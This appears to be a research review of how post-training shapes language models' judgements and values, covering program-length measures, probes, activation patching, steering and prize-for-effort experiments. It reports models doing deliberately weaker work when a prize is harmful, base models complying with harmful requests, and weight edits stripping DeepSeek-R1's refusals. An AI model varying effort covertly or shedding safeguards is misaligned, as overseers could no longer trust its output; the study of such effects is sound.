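"Superficial" could mean that adapting a model takes few examples, changes few parameters, or requires only a prompt. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, puts all three on one scale by treating each as a short computer program.

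A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, a probability for each input and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ whose average score is at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

If the program can use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting them towards its length, the complexity becomes $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference between the two:

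$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

For example, a program that solves school arithmetic problems written in English would have to be very long, because it has to interpret English. A program that can call on a language model can be much shorter, because it only has to get the model to solve the problem. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many tasks of practical interest, $C(T_\delta)$ is large but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report which scores are possible at each program length, rather than setting a threshold for how small $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ must be to count as superficial.

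No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. They tested these on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. The tasks were solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K, translating English to French, and following instructions that a computer can check, such as writing without commas.

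Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest Olmo model to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. The model's 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each, around 420,000 times the size of the 151-kilobyte program.

Some adaptations needed much longer programs. The smaller Olmo base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, 67.6%. SmolLM3 kept improving until around 50 billion bits, about enough to store a complete new set of its weights. After post-training, both models scored higher, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. Post-training had put most of what the long programs had supplied into the weights. This may be partly because both models' post-training data included examples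 for the mathematics and instruction tests.

One could treat "respond to requests as a decent person would" as a task of this kind. A short program for it would be good evidence that the model has evaluative knowledge, which both the linkage view and the inert-knowledge view already accept. But the program for helping with every fraud might be just as short. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure to estimate how much easier an openly released model makes it to gain unsafe abilities.

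### Gains that continue with more data

If post-training only taught a model which format to use, a few hundred examples should bring most of the benefit. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasingly large sets of examples. Performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.8. Most formatting mistakes disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept declining as the training set grew.

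They also found a problem with the way LIMA was evaluated. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's only 0.24% of the time. A judge can evidently prefer an answer that sounds like a helpful assistant even when the answer is wrong. Judges assessing a model's values could make the same mistake, since an answer can sound conscientious regardless of what produced it.

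Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition allows for continuing gains because it includes the target score. A task might need very little information to reach 78% accuracy and much more to reach 95%. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it means giving up the stronger claim that post-training adds only format.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) asked how much of post-training is restyling. They changed only the last step of a base model, which turns the final activation into scores for the next token. This made the model organise its answers. The base model had answered mathematics problems directly and sometimes wrongly, while the restyled one began with "To find", worked through numbered steps and reached more sensible answers. But restyling alone did not produce good performance on GSM8K,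 so they concluded that post-training for reasoning is not superficial.

Their result depends on defining superficial knowledge as whatever a change to the last step can bring out. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that programs that change only the last step were longer and less accurate than the alternatives, and saw no reason to restrict the definition to them. A model's knowledge of good and bad could be present in its earlier layers even if changing the last one doesn't bring it out.

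### Whether there is a neutral core

Zhicheng Lin, in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), criticizes the idea that post-training is a thin layer over a neutral model. Lin points out that SFT and RLHF change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The base model isn't neutral, since its training text reflects its writers' norms and omissions, so post-training replaces one set of tendencies with another.

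His main example is DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model that refuses some political questions or answers them with the party line. Some of this censorship comes from filters on the company's servers, which people can avoid by running the model themselves, and the rest is in the weights. When a prompt mixed a reasoning problem with a politically sensitive question, the model sometimes stopped reasoning step by step. Other groups later fine-tuned or edited the weights and reported that the refusals largely disappeared while the model's other abilities remained.

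The example is evidence against a detachable filter, but it doesn't show that knowledge and disposition are inseparable. If editing can remove a refusal without affecting the model's other abilities, the disposition to refuse can change without much change in what the model knows, which is how the inert-knowledge view describes a trained aversion. But political censorship is a poor test of moral judgement, because few of the people who wrote the pretraining text would have thought it wrong to discuss the Tiananmen protests. A refusal to help defraud pensioners agrees with a judgement the model learned in pretraining, so it could depend on that judgement in a way that R1's political refusals do not.

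### Authorship judgements before and after post-training

Laubrock's study of German texts separated what a model represents from how it uses the information, which scores and program lengths don't do. Models had to say whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. The six base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, were two sizes of Gemma 3 plus Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. For each text, Laubrock compared the probabilities a model gave to "KI", the German abbreviation for AI, and "Mensch", meaning human.

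The measure of success was $d'$, which comes from signal detection theory. It describes how well a judge can tell two kinds of thing apart, regardless of which answer the judge is inclined to give. If $H$ is the proportion of AI texts that the judge calls AI (hits) and $F$ is the proportion of human texts that the judge calls AI (false alarms), then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose that the judge calls half of the human texts AI, so that $z(F) = 0$. A $d'$ of 0.50 then corresponds to 69% hits, and a $d'$ of 0.16 to 56%. If the judge merely becomes readier to say "AI", hits and false alarms both rise and $d'$ needn't change. A negative $d'$ means that the judge finds human texts more AI-like than AI texts, which no bias towards one answer can explain. Many of the models gave the same answer to almost every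 text, so Laubrock calculated $d'$ from how their probabilities ranked the texts.

Probes on the models' activations reached a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The $d'$ of the models' own answers was mostly close to zero, and often below it. Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers in 14 of 18 comparisons that used the same prompt before and after. The average change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11), equivalent to the fall from 69% to 56% hits in the example above. Individual results varied widely. The larger Gemma model's $d'$ fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the summaries, while OLMo 2's rose from −0.07 to 0.28 on the chats. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change occurred during SFT.

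A classifier that used only word frequencies separated the texts as well as the probes did, so the differences the models missed weren't subtle. On the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words and a high share of nouns as signs of AI authorship, although in these messages those features indicated human authorship. Laubrock suggests that this may be an outdated stereotype, learned from writing about earlier, more formal AI systems. Sixteen correctly labelled examples in the prompt improved the answers in most cases, but post-trained models still did worse than their base models.

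Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate. When the prompt said that 80% of the texts were by AI instead of 20%, an ideal judge would shift the log odds of "AI" by $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. Base models shifted theirs by 6 to 51% of this amount. Five of the six post-trained models shifted theirs by 1.3 to 3.9 times this amount, as if the statement were a hint about which answer the user expected. A post-trained model's verdict may therefore depend more on what the prompt says about the case, although part of the increase is because post-trained models gave more extreme probabilities overall.

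### Locating the change

The post-trained version of a model has the same structure as the base version and starts from its weights, so researchers can combine the two. In model stitching, the lower layers come from one version and the upper layers from the other. If post-training affected only the last stage of processing, how well the combined model judges would depend on which version supplied the upper layers.

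Laubrock found the reverse for authorship. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus had a $d'$ of 0.43 and the version after SFT had −0.04. A model with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base version and the rest from the SFT version reached 0.59, while the opposite combination fell to −0.50. The early layers therefore mattered most. Both combinations fell outside the range of the two originals, so stitching layers together also has effects of its own. It is better evidence of which weights account for the difference than of where the model computes its answer.

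Activation patching replaces one version's activations at chosen positions in the prompt, such as the tokens of the text, with the other version's activations at the same positions. Halfway up the network, exchanging the activations at the text made almost no difference to the authorship judgements. Exchanging them at the positions after the text, which contain the question and the cue for the answer, moved the base version of Apertus's judgement from 0.43 to −0.42 and the SFT version's from −0.04 to 0.41. The results for OLMo 2 were similar.

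Probes gave similar results. A probe trained on one version's activations at the text worked nearly as well on the other version, but it lost much more accuracy at the last position, where the model forms its answer. Post-training seems to have left the representation of the text largely intact while changing how the model uses it to answer a question. In the lower layers of Apertus, though, the activations at the text also carried part of the change.

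### A case where post-training helped

The German texts are confidential or under copyright, so Laubrock repeated the analysis with public data. The task was to classify statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" as true or false. The dataset had 748 pairs of one true and one false statement, which limits $d'$ to 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
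| OLMo 2 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes separated true from false perfectly in all of these base models, but two of the models hardly used the information or ranked the statements the wrong way round. SFT corrected both models. Qwen3 and OLMo 3 had neither problem, and OLMo 3 became slightly worse after SFT. The Gemma models also improved, but their base versions rarely gave either of the two possible answers, so those results are less certain.

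In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements without "not" ranked false negated statements above true ones. The errors may have arisen because the probe's scores reflected only whether the city and the country belonged together. After SFT, the probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

In Apertus, most of the repair appeared at the positions after the statement, but in OLMo 2, replacing only the layer 12 activations at the statement itself gave the base model 82% of the improvement. SFT had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement as well as how it uses the representation, so post-training can change more than the readout, even for questions of fact.

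### Setting the readout with 2,000 labels

SFT might improve a judgement when the training data contain valid examples of it and distort it when they don't. Laubrock searched the SFT data for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. This fits the idea but doesn't establish it, since the two judgements differ in many other ways.

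Laubrock therefore trained several copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations and added 1,994 authorship judgements of news articles to the training data for some of them. One group of copies got correct labels and another got random labels. A third group was instead trained to classify the same articles by topic (politics, business or society), which is unrelated to authorship. The table shows the $d'$ of the copies' answers about authorship.

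| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the models' answers on news, and also on textbook summaries, which the training hadn't included. It made their answers on the chats worse than guessing. The probes could still read authorship from the activations about as well as before, so the models hadn't lost the information. They had learned to use the features that distinguish AI news from human news, and those features are misleading on chat messages.

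A further test supports this explanation. Laubrock fitted a probe to the original base model using news articles, then used it to score the chats. The answers of the copies trained with correct labels had a rank correlation of 0.68 with these scores, compared with 0.04 for the copies trained with random labels. Training with correct labels had connected the answers to something the base model already represented.

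The linkage argument depends on this kind of change, and about 2,000 examples were enough to produce it. But the training connected the answers to whatever features separated the labelled texts, and those features were a good guide to authorship only in some kinds of text. If post-training does the same with good and bad, a model might learn to refuse fraud from features that mark fraudulent requests in ordinary conversations, and then make mistakes where those features mean something else. The training study also didn't reproduce the decline that official post-training caused in OLMo 2, so the source of that decline is still unknown.

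### From authorship to good and bad

These experiments show at most that post-training can connect a representation to an answer. Extending the results to values is risky, because a model can label a text "AI" without treating anything as good. Even if its representation of authorship were perfectly connected to its answers, the model might have no preference about who writes what. The same is true of its representations of truth and arithmetic.

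Judgements of good and bad also get more attention in post-training than authorship does. Developers include many requests that an assistant should refuse, so moral judgements might resemble the negated statements, where post-training helped. But a base model's verdict on a leak of company emails depends heavily on who seems to be writing, unlike the fact of whether Bokaro is in China. Researchers can score a moral judgement against a fixed answer only where nearly everyone agrees.

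Researchers could still apply the same methods to requests for help with fraud, exchanging activations between a base model and its SFT version and measuring how the probability of a refusal changes. If exchanging only the activations at positions after the request transferred the refusal, post-training would have left the model's representation of the fraud mostly unchanged and changed what the model does with it. Some of the requests would have to be ones where judgement and surface cues conflict, such as politely worded frauds.

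### Expressed values at each stage

Experiments on values have mostly measured which values a model's answers favour. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT did most to set the positions models take, and that preference training on standard data usually changed little. A larger test used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, and its results partly conflict with these findings. The test included 43,960 requests, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "goal orientation" or "intellectual property rights". Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured or opposed the two values. The researchers used these ratings to estimate a score for each value, much as Gilg and colleagues estimated utilities from Gemma's choices between tasks.

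The scores changed most during SFT on ordinary assistant dialogues and during DPO. An earlier round of SFT on worked reasoning changed them less, and the final reinforcement learning stage changed them least, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. The base model often complied with harmful requests. SFT made the model more cautious, but DPO then reversed much of that change, even though the developers had carefully selected the preference data.

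Part of this pattern comes from how the test works. For many of the values, a refusal counts as the answer that most favours the value, so a model that refuses more often seems to gain dozens of values at once. The researchers wrote a second version of the test with requests less likely to provoke refusals, but values related to safety still tended to rise and fall together. These values may share a source in the model, but a general tendency towards caution would produce the same result without any judgement about the individual values.

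The model's evaluative knowledge probably stayed roughly the same while its behaviour moved in one direction during SFT and back during DPO. It seems unlikely that the model learned during SFT that people condemn harmful acts and then forgot this during DPO. On the linkage view, DPO would have weakened the connection between judgement and behaviour, whereas on the inert-knowledge view it would have weakened a habit of refusing. The test can't distinguish between these views because it measured the model's answers at each stage but did not independently measure its judgements.

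### Predicting value changes from the training data

If researchers understand how post-training produces these changes, they should be able to predict them from the data. The same researchers tried this with several models. For each value, they used sample answers to find a direction in the model's activations. For each pair in a preference dataset, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. They then averaged these differences over the dataset and measured how far the average pointed along each value's direction. The values with the largest results should rise most in training.

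The predicted and actual rankings of value changes were positively correlated for most models. Using 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as using all of it. Much of the predictions' success may come from predicting a single shift towards or away from caution, and the researchers describe their overall results as somewhat inconclusive. A separate program that only summarised the text often predicted the changes better for SFT, while the model's own activations predicted them better for DPO.

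Training on a dataset of buggy code lowered some of the model's safety-related values, even though the requests were harmless programming tasks. The text summaries didn't predict this, but the model's activations did, moderately well. How post-training changes behaviour seems to depend partly on how the model already represents the training examples. This gives the linkage view some support, but it doesn't establish that the relevant representation was a judgement that buggy code is bad.

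In another failed prediction, the content of the data was misleading. The chosen answers in a dataset meant to teach harmlessness were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but training made the model less safe. The researchers think this happened because even the chosen answers were much less safe than what the model would have written by itself. The model moved away from what people would have judged best, even though they had correctly picked the better answer in each pair.

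## Testing whether the judgement moves choices and effort

Most experiments on post-training compare a model's answers before and after that stage. Researchers can also intervene on a finished assistant by telling it to like something new and checking whether its evaluations change to match, by altering its activations while it chooses, or by offering it a prize for good work. Gemma-3-27B largely passes the first two tests. In a separate study of seven other models, none did reliably better work for the prizes it preferred.

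### Following instructed likes and dislikes

Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to the choices Gemma makes without special instructions. A probe that had only learned to recognise mathematics would still give mathematics high scores after someone told Gemma to hate it.

They therefore added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt. The early version of the study, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather. Each subject had a friendly instruction, a hostile instruction and six tasks about it. For every task, the researchers recorded how much the instruction changed the probe's score and Gemma's chance of choosing the task. The two changes correlated at about 0.95 on tasks about the instructed subject. Across all tasks, including unrelated ones, the correlation in the early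 version was 0.65.

The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because half of the instructions push upwards and half push downwards. Suppose that friendly instructions raise both the choice rate and the probe's score by 0.4 on average, that hostile ones lower both by 0.4, and that each measurement also varies by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation is then

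$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.94,$$

even though, among the friendly instructions alone, the probe's score contains no information about which task gained most. A correlation this high could therefore mean only that the score moves in the right direction.

Harder versions of the test give better evidence. In one, the prompt described Gemma as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious, or the reverse, and the task might be a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt didn't determine how Gemma should weigh the two, but the probe's score still correlated with Gemma's choices (0.88). In another, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography, and the researchers changed only one sentence, from an interest in some subject to a dislike of it. The probe ranked the task that matched the sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. A probe for a different model, Qwen-3.5-122B,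 did so in 26 of 28.

Attention to a subject can't explain these results, since "adore" and "hate" both draw attention to cheese but move the score in opposite directions. A commenter on the early version suggested that the probe might register what the model's text is likely to turn to next, rather than how good a task is. Gilg replied that the probe reads activations from prompts with only one task, so it can't be registering which of two tasks the model will choose. But each of those prompts asks the model to do the task, so the probe could still be registering how likely the model is to go along with the request.

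Gilg and colleagues also had the models read requests to repeat true or false statements. The probe gave higher scores to the true ones, though nobody had trained it on truth. In Gemma, the two groups were about 1.9 standard deviations apart. If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen true statement would outscore a randomly chosen false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and about 82% of the time in Qwen. So the direction is probably broader than a liking for certain tasks, and might represent something like goodness in general or what a helpful assistant ought to produce.

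Gemma's evaluation therefore changes when what it favours changes, as an evaluative representation should. This is only part of what would support the linkage view, because someone can dislike cheese without judging that cheese is bad. The linkage view is about judgements a model learned in pretraining, and these experiments did not measure such a judgement separately from the choices it might explain.

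### Steering the choice

Steering Gemma with this direction at the tokens of the two tasks had a modest effect in the early version of the study and a very large one in the later version.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Layer (of 62) | 31 | 23 |
| Strength, relative to typical activation size | 3% | 6% |
| Task pairs | 300 on which Gemma's choice varied | 150, balanced between harmful and harmless tasks |
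| Change in Gemma's choices | about 17% | from about 1% to about 99% |
| Random direction | −0.8% on average | no effect |

On the utility scale from the choice experiments, the later effect is about five times as large as the earlier one. For an evenly matched pair, a rise from 50% to 67% is equivalent to adding 0.44 to the difference in utility, and a rise from 50% to 99% is equivalent to adding 2.33.

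The choice of layer probably explains most of the difference. Stronger steering alone doesn't explain it, because in the early version the effect peaked at a strength of 3%, and Gemma's output became incoherent beyond 5%. The early version used layer 31, where the probe predicted utilities best. The later version tested layers throughout the network. Steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 and peaked at 23, so the best layer for predicting utilities was not the best one for steering.

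A further experiment suggests why. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma a pair of tasks and recorded the activations at the token that closes the user's message. They then showed it the same pair in the opposite order and replaced the activations at that token with the recorded ones. Replacing all layers switched Gemma's choice 57% of the time. Replacing a single layer switched it more than half the time for layers 28 to 34, but almost never for layers up to 24 or for layer 35. Gemma seems to evaluate each task at the task's own tokens, then form its choice at the end of the message, where later processing uses it. Steering the task tokens at layer 31 would then come too late to have its full effect.

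Part of what Gemma stores at the end of the message encodes only a position, roughly "take the second one", whatever the second task is. The pasted activations changed the choice about 84% of the time when the second prompt contained the same two tasks, and still did so about 31% of the time when it contained two unrelated ones.

The random-direction control rules out the possibility that any large enough disturbance would have the same effect. The range from 1% to 99% is less reliable, because Gilg and colleagues chose the maximum strength after looking at the results for the 150 pairs. However, a separate check confirmed that Gemma's output stayed coherent up to that strength.

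### What steering leaves open

To test whether Gemma relies on the direction when nobody is steering, Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations at every token and had Gemma choose again. It made the same choice on 98 to 99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23.

This is compatible with the steering result. Suppose a choice depends on the sum of twenty internal signals, each adding 1 in favour of the same task. Deleting one signal lowers the total to 19 and leaves the choice unchanged, but adding −40 to that signal brings the total to −20 and reverses the choice. An experimenter could therefore control the model through a signal that makes almost no difference to its ordinary choices.

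But removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the preference direction, leaving agreement at 75 to 96%. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a random removal may disrupt directions the model is using. If so, Gemma relies less on the preference direction than on a random one, which fits poorly with the idea that the preference direction carries its evaluation.

They also removed the direction from the data and trained a new probe on what remained. It predicted utilities about as well as before on familiar topics but failed on topics outside its training set, so what remained was mostly topic-specific. Gemma might therefore base its everyday choices on many narrow features, such as whether a request is mathematical or harmful, and seldom use a more general evaluation that is also available. That would resemble a collection of habits more than a judgement that controls its choices.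 One could test this by removing the direction and giving Gemma tasks unlike any in the study, where the general evaluation should matter if it matters anywhere.

The steering result may also be specific to Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs, the probe for Qwen-3.5-122B predicted utilities better than Gemma's did, but steering changed Qwen's choices by only about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Increasing the steering strength up to fortyfold didn't help. Qwen sends each token through a selection of specialised subnetworks, and steering in a single direction tends to work less well in models of this type. The failure may therefore be a limitation of the method, but Gemma is still the only model in which these researchers have shown that the direction affects choices.

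It is also unclear whether the direction represents a task as good or acts as an instruction to choose it. If it represents the task as good, steering with it should also change how the model rates the task. In the early version, steering at a task's tokens changed choices but had no noticeable effect on Gemma's ratings of the task, which favours the instruction reading. Steering at the start of Gemma's own turn moved its ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good", which favours the other reading. The early steering was weak and used a late layer, so repeating the ratings experiment at layer 23 would be more informative.

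None of these experiments used a direction derived from moral judgements. A more direct test of the linkage view would be to find a direction in base Gemma that separates acts people condemn from acts they approve of, then use it to steer the post-trained model's choices. If the model's judgement of fraud keeps it from choosing fraudulent tasks, shifting its representation of the fraud towards approval should make it choose such tasks more often.

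### Expecting to succeed

In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a situation is the reward that a system can expect from there on, so a chess position has a high value if the player is likely to win from it. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something like this in Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Gemma-3-27B.

They had another model write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash, and the user replies with +1 or −1. After some wrong guesses, the player discovers the criterion. Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph after the discovery and compared the activations after the point where it met the criterion with those before. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", for example, they compared the words after the dash with the words before it. The average difference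 over all conversations is the value axis,

$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{after}} - \overline{h}_{\text{before}},$$

where $\overline{h}$ is the mean activation. The axis also separated the two parts of a paragraph when the criterion was one that they hadn't used to construct it.

On competition mathematics problems, Qwen's activations were higher along the axis when it wrote that its answer was right, and dropped just before it wrote phrases such as "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering towards high value made Qwen more likely to write that it would get the right answer and less likely to revise its approach. Steering towards low value made it revise more often and write code full of rambling comments.

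Jiang and colleagues also used DPO to train 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. The preferred word had the highest value of the options in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance, and in 36% afterwards. The training also affected unrelated coding tasks. When a copy that preferred the word "keyboard" had to use it in variable names, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as if it were more confident. Copies that had learned to avoid a word wrote longer code with more comments when they had to use it.

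Still, the axis measures progress towards a goal, whatever the goal is, and expecting success is different from valuing. A con artist can be confident that a fraud is going well, and someone can care deeply about a project they expect to fail. The experiment with words makes this difference clearer. Nothing in pretraining would have taught the model that "keyboard" is better than "harmonica", so training produced both the preference and the confidence without an earlier judgement to connect to. This is closer to a trained disposition than to the linkage view.

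The axis doesn't control choices either. When Jiang and colleagues steered the tokens of one option in the user's list towards high value, Qwen did not pick that option more often. They built a second direction, the boundary axis, by comparing the player's first successful paragraph, before the user had approved it, with the paragraphs that followed. Steering an option along this axis raised the rate at which Qwen picked it from about 38% to 44%. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to earn the user's approval. If they are right, the direction that affects choice may represent approval rather than goodness, which is the shortcut that threatens the linkage argument.

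### Offering prizes for better work

Choosing one task over another takes a model no effort. In people, willingness to work for something is a sign of really wanting it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), the full paper behind *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer.

The experiments used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people of some nationality or religion, saving animals, or adopting a policy. The choices were consistent enough that a utility scale predicted about 94% of new ones. Developers presumably hadn't intended some of the preferences, such as valuing atheists' lives above Christians'.

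The models then entered imaginary writing competitions. A typical task was an essay in favour of replacing street parking with bike lanes, and the prize was that a sponsor would pay for a programme to save 60 giant pandas. The other tasks were grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each model wrote one piece for a prize in the top third of its own ranking of outcomes and another for a prize in the bottom third, from otherwise identical prompts. Three other models compared the two pieces in both orders, without seeing the prizes.

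To check that the quality of the work could vary, Zhou and Ackerman also compared prompts with and without an appeal for maximum effort, and prompts that called the model "world-class" or "skilled". In another comparison, they offered either a harmful outcome, such as funding for bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, or no prize. The table shows how often the judges preferred the piece written under the first condition named, excluding ties.

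| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred or dispreferred prize | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Appeal for effort or none | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful prize or none | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

Preferred prizes made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the overall result runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit is at most 3.6 percentage points above chance. The appeal for effort produced a benefit of 26.8 points. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. Preferred prizes also failed to improve on the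 ordinary prompt, which the appeal for effort easily beat, so the models weren't already doing their best.

These were writing tasks, on which a model could produce visibly better work by making more effort. Zhou and Ackerman had first tried an appeal for effort on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but it didn't raise scores. The null result on the writing tasks might not extend to other kinds of work.

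The results with harmful prizes give the linkage view more support, because something about the outcome did affect the work. The models' judgement of the outcome may have made them less willing to contribute, or a trained aversion to words like "bioweapons" may have affected their work without causing an outright refusal. Zhou and Ackerman removed refusals before the comparison, so it includes only work from models that complied. A test that describes harmful outcomes in polite language could help separate the two explanations.

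### Reports of motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models behave as if they have motivation. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale up to 100. The models rated coding tasks highly and repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion, low. Later, in a separate session, each model chose between pairs of tasks, and the tasks it consistently chose had ratings about 12 points higher on average. Another model judged the quality of the work, which correlated with the motivation ratings at 0.33 to 0.41.

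Those correlations correspond to 11 to 17% of the variation in quality, and differences in ability could explain them. A model may give a low rating to a task it can't do well, and then do it badly. The models' explanations for low ratings mentioned inability as well as tedium. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize. They also suggest, in the discussion of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, that a model's report of how much it likes a task may itself be a prediction of how well it will do.

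In other experiments, Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the text before it. Describing the task as meaningless or futile reliably reduced effort and quality. Positive framings, such as offering a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects that varied between models. The futility prompt included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction not to try. The drop in effort therefore fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models respond to text about how hard to work.

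A threat of losing money fits less well. It consistently led to longer answers, and in every model except Llama 3.1 it increased effort and performance more than a promise of money did. Since the models have no money to lose, this may reflect how people in the training text respond to threatened losses. The two studies disagree more about what to call their results than about the results themselves. Models vary their effort in response to cues, but neither study found that things a model prefers reliably work as incentives.

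### Whether the prizes were a fair test

One objection to Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is that the models could probably tell the scenario wasn't real. No sponsor was going to save any pandas, and a person who knew this would have no reason to write a better essay for the pandas' sake. Zhou and Ackerman reply that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did affect the models' work, and that in their written reasoning the models seldom expressed suspicion and more often took the scenario at face value.

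The effect of harmful outcomes shows that the models took in the text about the sponsor, but it doesn't show that they believed it. Someone asked to write an essay for an imaginary bioweapons fund might write a worse one just because the idea is repellent. The written reasoning is better evidence, although a model can act on a doubt without writing it down. The prompt also told the models to "focus solely on the essay topic", which could have discouraged them from giving any weight to the prize.

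One commenter proposed a more natural scenario, in which a student asks for help with a class that would lead to a career saving giant pandas. That would be easier to believe, but the connection between one good answer and any panda's survival would be much weaker. A more explicit connection, however, gives the model a stronger hint about how the experimenter expects it to behave.

Another commenter asked for comparison data from people. It isn't obvious that people would write noticeably better essays for 60 pandas than for some less popular animal, especially if they already took pride in their work. If they wouldn't, we would learn little from the result about how models differ from us. Zhou and Ackerman agree that human data would be useful but say that collecting it was beyond the project's scope and budget. They think their main point stands anyway, and for these models and tasks it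 does, because a consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't establish that a model will work for the outcomes at the top. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* also makes the stronger suggestion that the default assumption should be that models have no desires, which is harder to defend when nobody knows how people would do on the same test.

### Desires, judgements, feelings and role-play

Even a positive result would leave several interpretations open. Williams (2026) considers them in *Do bots feel bad?*, which examines whether language models have functional valence, meaning states that play the role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not the models consciously experience anything. An internal state that predicts what a model prefers might be a desire, which moves the model towards a goal, or a value judgement, like the belief that gold is valuable. It might also be a felt good or bad state,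 a belief about having such a state, or part of playing a character who has one.

People can have one of these states without another. Someone with an addiction can want a drug badly, get it and feel little pleasure. An actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain. A calm chess player can compare the values of moves without feeling good or bad about any of them.

Williams regards Gilg and colleagues' steering experiment as the strongest evidence so far that a model uses a common currency, a single scale on which it compares very different options when it chooses. A utility scale that summarises a model's choices wouldn't be enough, because it could describe those choices even if the model had no common currency inside it. Williams adds that the model's choices stayed intact when the researchers removed the direction they had steered along, so they have found at most part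 of the mechanism. A common currency also need not involve feeling, as the chess player illustrates.

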